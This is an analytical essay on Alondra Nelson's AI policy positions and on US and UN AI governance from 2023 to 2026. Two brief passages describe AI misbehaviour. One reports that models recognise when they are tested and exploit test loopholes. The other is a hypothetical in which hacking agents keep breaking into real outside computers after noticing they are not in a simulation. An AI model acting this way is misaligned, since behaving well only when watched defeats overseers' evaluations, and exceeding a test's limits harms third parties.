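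Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Participants saw five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

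Headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Their ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harm also rose rather than fell, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12 rise was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In every group in the third experiment, participants considered AI more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and thought immediate harm more likely.

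One result does suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). In the larger third experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 points, indistinguishable from no effect. The paper's title is therefore a little too firm, but the experiments don't consistently show that headlines about existential risk make people care less about immediate harms.

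The experiments cannot show what happens to research budgets or legislators' time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that they count against a simple effect on individuals but leave open what institutions do. A government could fund only research on catastrophe while its citizens still worried about deepfakes.

### Replies to Nelson's argument

One reply is that Nelson mistakes the field's usual practice for its definition. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that safety research should include all efforts to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and that people should judge work on bias, misinformation and privacy by the same standards as other safety work. By this definition, the Blueprint is a work of AI safety. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, traces the Blueprint's idea of safety to conventional safety science. But *What Is AI Safety?* also acknowledges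 that the field has treated these topics as marginal, which is much of Nelson's complaint. The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* builds on her editorial with Lazar and finds considerable overlap in what the two camps want.

Broadening the definition of AI safety has a drawback too. When Vice President Kamala Harris defined it in 2023 to include threats to individuals and communities, *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (Chen, 2023) objected that policymaking was still anchored to "safe AI". Workers or tenants may not want a product even if it is safe. Nelson's question of whether to build a system covers this case, but only if it is possible to decide against building it.

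A more serious problem is that thick alignment includes no procedure for settling disagreements. Nelson wants the people affected to deliberate, but does not say what happens if they still disagree. Valenzuela and Harding describe one method, which Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project tried. The two organisations had about 1,000 Americans vote on rules for a language model and propose their own, kept the rules with enough support, and trained a model on them. The model performed as well as one trained on rules from Anthropic's staff and showed slightly less bias. But keeping only the rules that most people accept favours the majority, as members of the workshop audience pointed out, and a private company was still in charge.

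Technical methods also have this problem. Developers commonly train models on people's ratings of different answers. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, told the workshop that this assumes people's preferences are stable, do not depend on context and can be added together. Combining ratings is also a way of settling disagreements, and few users know that anyone has chosen it. Under Nelson's approach, somebody would still have to choose how to settle them, but the choice would at least be public.

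Wide participation is also slow. OSTP spent about a year on five principles. During 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, the programming tasks that AI agents could reliably complete grew from those that take a person under ten minutes to those that take about half an hour. Someone at the Stanford workshop asked how to keep such consultations from delaying justice. Nelson has two answers. She wants the discussion to begin before a product exists, and she told Green that companies need public trust because people will not widely adopt what they distrust. The second answer looks doubtful, because people seem willing to use a technology they do not trust. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week, and that AI has spread faster than the personal computer did.

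The objection that matters most to safety researchers is that a model that escapes its developers' control is dangerous no matter who wrote its rules. Bengio and colleagues found that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so developers could miss a dangerous ability before release. Public consultation will not fix this. Thick alignment depends on thin alignment in this respect, because even excellent rules agreed on by a town would be worthless if the model followed them only when observed.

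Control can also fail for reasons that are not purely technical. Suppose a company tests whether its AI agents can break into computer systems. It tells the agents the network is a simulation, but someone has left it connected to the internet, and the agents break into another organisation's computers. They find signs that the computers are real but carry on.

This would be a technical failure, and better alignment might have made the agents stop. It would also be a failure of the company that ran the test, because nobody there checked the connection. The other organisation would have borne the risk without agreeing to it. Engineers can work on making agents stop at the limits of a test, but on Nelson's argument, outsiders should have a say in whether a company may run tests where a mistake could put them at risk.

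## What has she asked of Congress, the United Nations and the White House?

On 24 October 2023, a year after OSTP published the Blueprint, Nelson went to the Senate to argue for laws that would do what the Blueprint, as a white paper, could not. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, had invited her and 20 others to discuss innovation at the second of nine "AI Insight Forums". These were private meetings moderated by senators, not committee hearings. Nelson does not appear to have testified about AI at a hearing, so her written statement for the forum is the best record of what she wants from Congress.

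Miller (2023) reports in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* that the guests disagreed sharply about regulation. A week earlier the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had published a manifesto that seemed to equate regulating AI with murder. Max Tegmark, a professor at MIT, had helped write an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The closed session was an odd setting for Nelson, who had spent a year trying to open up policymaking. Senator Elizabeth Warren had already called such sessions for tech giants a "terrible precedent".

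### What she asked Congress for

In her *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum on Innovation*, Nelson (2023) listed seven points on which she saw a growing consensus. Five come from the Blueprint and two are new. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, the four senators who ran the forums, published a policy roadmap in May 2024 that touched on all seven, some much more firmly than others.

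| Nelson's point, October 2023 | In the Blueprint? | Senate roadmap, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AI should be safe and effective for everyone | Yes | Companies should test their systems and hold back any that fall short of industry standards |
| People need data privacy protections | Yes | Supports a comprehensive federal privacy law |
| People should at least know when AI is in use | Yes, with an explanation as well | Committees should consider a law on disclosure |
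| People should be free to opt out | Yes, "where appropriate" | No general opt-out; committees should consider which tasks need a person involved |
| AI should not discriminate | Yes | Existing law should apply; committees should explore effects on different groups |
| AI should work for national security, not against it | No | A long section, with more money for military AI |
| The US should set international AI standards | No | Agencies should be able to pursue agreements with allies |

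Nelson's wording is sometimes weaker than the Blueprint's. A bank could satisfy her point about notice by telling the mortgage applicant that it used software, without explaining why it refused the loan. Her point about national security includes no requirements for the security agencies, which already had a lot of latitude under the Blueprint.

She asked Congress for laws that would protect people's data and set terms for its use, fund or authorise tools for assessing risks and auditing systems, and ban algorithmic discrimination. She also wanted basic consumer protections with a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming people. She wanted more even competition too, so that the same large companies would not dominate in the future.

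The senators' position was closest to Nelson's on privacy. They asked committees to consider whether the law needed new liability standards. Their firmest request was for at least $32 billion a year for non-military AI innovation. They had heard from more than 150 people, so the overlap with Nelson's list is not evidence that she persuaded them.

She was probably right that people agreed on the principles. Schumer reminded the forum that everyone at the previous one had raised a hand when he asked whether government should help regulate AI. Nelson acknowledged that people might still disagree about a "specific policy lever", but most disagreement over legislation is about such specifics, including who pays for safety tests and who can sue.

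Three years later, Congress is still arguing about this. The Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI* (2026) describes two possible alliances, one that wants to curb big technology companies and limit the pace of AI, and another that wants to speed up AI adoption. Transformer's "The strongest AI bills yet" (December 2026) describes three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which is law. One of them, the draft SAFE AI Act, would make developers liable for some of the harm their models do to third parties.

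In her statement, Nelson wrote that "now is not the time to pause" and that Congress should act. She did not say what would be paused, and she may only have meant that legislators should not wait. The line is not necessarily a rejection of Tegmark's letter, though it could sound like one because he was at the same forum.

### Does regulation spur innovation?

Nelson told the senators that a lack of regulation was "handcuffing innovation", because small businesses were cautious and researchers did not know where to focus. That claim has not held up well, since Congress has still passed no comprehensive AI law and people have adopted AI very quickly anyway. She might answer that this is the wrong kind of innovation. After the forum she told Miller that government should help steer investment towards public goods, such as tackling climate change and unequal health care.

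She also claimed that regulation often spurs innovation. The best of her three examples is the catalytic converter. In the Clean Air Act of 1970, Congress told carmakers to cut the main pollutants in exhaust by about 90% within a few years. Converters already existed, but few drivers would have paid extra to clean other people's air. By the 1975 model year, most new American cars had one. Nelson said only that the law encouraged manufacturers to make and use more converters.

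Her other two examples are weaker. Under the Clean Water Act of 1972, the federal government also gave cities billions of dollars to build treatment plants, so regulation was not the only cause of modern wastewater treatment. The Federal Aviation Administration did limit aircraft noise, but the quieter engines that met its limits also burned less fuel, so airlines had another reason to buy them. Nelson also cited ARPA-H, but this federal health agency mainly funds research, so its success would show only that public money can spur innovation.

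In her three examples, regulators could measure the result, in grams of pollutant or in decibels, and engineers had some freedom in how to achieve it. Some AI rules could work the same way. A legislature could limit the gap between racial groups in how often mortgage software wrongly rejects people, which would give lenders a reason to pay for better software. New York's hiring law requires an audit but sets no minimum score, so it gives employers little reason to look for a fairer tool. Many other harms, such as a teenager's dependence on a chatbot, have no agreed measure.

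There is also evidence that digital rules can reduce the supply of apps. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied Google's app store before and after the European Union's privacy law took effect in 2018. About a third of the available apps disappeared, and the number of new ones fell by half. This precedent is more relevant than the catalytic converter because Europe's law resembles some of what Nelson wants on data, and it is discouraging for small developers. The study does not show that the privacy people gained was worth less than the apps they lost.

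In *Disrupting the Disruption Narrative*, Nelson (2025) also rejects the criticism that it is too early to write rules for a technology that changes so fast. She argues that governments can apply existing laws immediately, write new ones where there are gaps, and revise them often. In 2022, for example, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission explained how disability law applies to hiring software. She also argues that law sometimes lags because companies want it to. Uber and Lyft entered cities while insisting that taxi rules did not apply to them.

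Her model for frequent revision is NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which has version numbers like software. But NIST can revise the framework easily partly because compliance is voluntary. A binding rule that changed every year would be expensive to follow, especially for the small companies she wants to help. Existing laws also protect people only if agencies enforce them. In January 2026, less than a year after the essay, she described how the Trump administration had shut down or constrained the agencies that used to enforce these laws.

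### The United Nations

Two days after the Senate forum, UN Secretary-General António Guterres announced a High-level Advisory Body on AI. Nelson was one of its 39 members, who served in a personal capacity. The body's final report, *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), found that 118 countries, mostly poorer ones, were not involved in any of seven major international initiatives on AI governance.

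The body made seven recommendations. It wanted an international scientific panel to assess what is known about AI, and a regular dialogue where governments could compare their policies. It proposed an exchange for technical standards, a network to train officials and researchers, and a global fund to help countries that lack computing power and data. It also recommended a common framework for governing AI training data, and a small AI office in the UN secretariat to coordinate the work. It did not recommend an international agency with powers to inspect and enforce, but said governments might need one if the risks became more serious.

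This was a collective text, so it would be wrong to credit Nelson with any of its proposals. But it is in some tension with what she had just told the Senate, that the United States should set international AI standards, "not let those standards be set for us". Many of the 118 countries could make the same objection to standards that Americans write.

The UN has since created the panel and the dialogue, neither of which can bind a government or a company. The General Assembly settled the terms for both in August 2025 and appointed the panel's 40 experts in February 2026, with the United States voting against. The panel publishes an annual summary of the evidence but does not prescribe policy. The Assembly scheduled the first dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

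In November 2026 Guterres went further, calling on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, "UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year", November 2026). American opposition is the obvious obstacle. Michael Kratsios, who now runs OSTP, told the Security Council in September 2025 that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally. Most of the companies that build the most capable models are American, so a framework without the United States would have limited reach.

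### Has Trump deregulated AI?

Nelson (2026), in *The mirage of AI deregulation*, argues that the Trump administration has rearranged AI regulation rather than removed it. The administration says it is removing the rules that held AI back, and Nelson grants that it has rescinded Biden-era policies, but she considers its approach one of the most interventionist towards any technology in a generation.

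She explained this a week later in a panel discussion, Data & Society's *One Year Later* (2026). The government has bought a stake in the chipmaker Intel and uses trade controls to influence who gets advanced chips and the minerals needed to make them. It decides which foreign researchers can have visas and which research gets federal money. It has also repeatedly tried to stop states from governing AI, which lawyers call pre-emption. These actions all affect what companies build and who builds it.

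Nelson is mainly concerned about accountability. Before a federal agency adopts an ordinary rule, it usually has to publish a draft and consider public comments, and people can challenge the final version in court. Nelson called these procedures deeply imperfect, but said the new methods offer no notice, no comment period and no judicial review. Officials can decide in private to buy part of a company, and the public finds out afterwards.

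She overstated the point about the courts. In February 2026, a month after she spoke, the Supreme Court struck down many of Trump's tariffs. But she is right about export controls, which Congress has exempted from most of the usual procedures for making and challenging rules.

Several of these methods are also older than the Trump administration. In August 2022, while Nelson was running OSTP, President Biden signed a law giving large subsidies to chipmakers. Three days after OSTP published the Blueprint, his administration sharply restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Nelson acknowledged on the panel that both administrations had understood how much AI depends on minerals. So she is partly describing how the United States treats any technology it considers strategic. Buying shares in companies and campaigning against state AI laws are more distinctive.

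### The case for one national rule

In December 2025 Trump announced a "One Rule" order on AI, warning that 50 states with their own rules and approvals would destroy American leadership "in its infancy". The administration's main arguments are that start-ups cannot afford to comply with 50 sets of rules, that a large state such as California can in effect regulate the whole country because a model is available in every state at once, and that all this slows American companies in their competition with China.

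The first two arguments are reasonable. A company selling mortgage software nationally would rather test it against one definition of discrimination than 50. The third argument is more doubtful. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls it the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country becomes more secure by giving up safety oversight to win a race. Abiri accepts that AI raises real national security problems, but thinks they require stronger regulation.

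A more basic problem was that the order contained no national rule. A president cannot cancel state laws on his own, and the Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 against stopping states from regulating AI for ten years. Trump instead told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones, and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that had them. He also asked for proposals for a federal law. If the lawsuits succeeded before Congress acted, the mortgage applicant could lose her state's protection with no federal protection to replace it. None of the three proposals that Transformer describes would override stronger state laws.

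### Does "regulation" still mean anything?

If buying shares in Intel counts as regulating AI, it is hard to think of a government policy towards AI that doesn't, which makes the word less useful. People usually use "regulation" to mean general rules that companies must follow and that protect someone. By that definition, the administration has deregulated AI in some important ways. For example, it dropped the requirement for federal agencies to reduce algorithmic discrimination, and a stake in a chipmaker does not replace that requirement.

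Nelson partly anticipates this. She said on the panel that none of these measures is regulation "in the textbook sense", and she often speaks of governance or steering instead. Those words are better because the government can steer the industry more while protecting people less, and both seem to have happened. Calling all of it regulation hides the loss of protection, which matters more to the people the Blueprint was meant to protect.

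Her argument is still a useful correction. Someone who believes the government has left AI alone will look for rules, find few, and miss decisions about visas and research grants, which can have large effects. If the government stops funding research on algorithmic discrimination, for instance, anyone who wants to regulate it later will have less evidence.

### Voluntary tests and outside auditors

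On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. He also told agencies to develop ways of measuring the models' hacking abilities and to set up a clearinghouse for information about security flaws. NPR's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* called the order a shift from the administration's hands-off approach. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) described it as an example of that approach, because companies may refuse the testing.

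The way the order came about fits Nelson's argument. *New AI Executive Order* (Cooper, Cease and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump pulled an earlier version at the last minute, when technology executives were already at the White House for the signing. He said he was worried about losing the American lead in AI. If an agency had been making an ordinary rule, the public could have read the draft and the objections to it. The administration has since completed the framework for the reviews, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

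The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September 2026, is a harder test, and its commitments are voluntary. "What's In A Name?" (Arnold & Porter, November 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI. "Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor" (Reuters, December 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

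At first sight, the accord counts against Nelson. It is not heavy-handed, since the companies can walk away, and investors and founders at a San Francisco technology conference were delighted, according to KQED's *AI Founders Cheer Trump’s Calls for the Industry to Police Itself*. The accord also includes outside auditing, which she has wanted for years.

But a company may find it hard to refuse a president whose administration also controls its export licences and government contracts. The government's experts may not be very independent either. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Commerce Department's AI safety centre, meant to be independent, were reporting informally to a White House office. This is the kind of influence Nelson described in January, because it depends on private requests and leaves the public little to challenge.

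Under the accord's timetable, the companies have to hire their auditors before the minimum standards exist, so the auditors may begin work without knowing what counts as a pass. New York's experience suggests that it also matters who pays the auditor and whether the company can keep a bad result secret. Even a strict audit of these six companies would do little for the mortgage applicant, because it would examine the developers' controls rather than how her bank uses software to judge loan applications.
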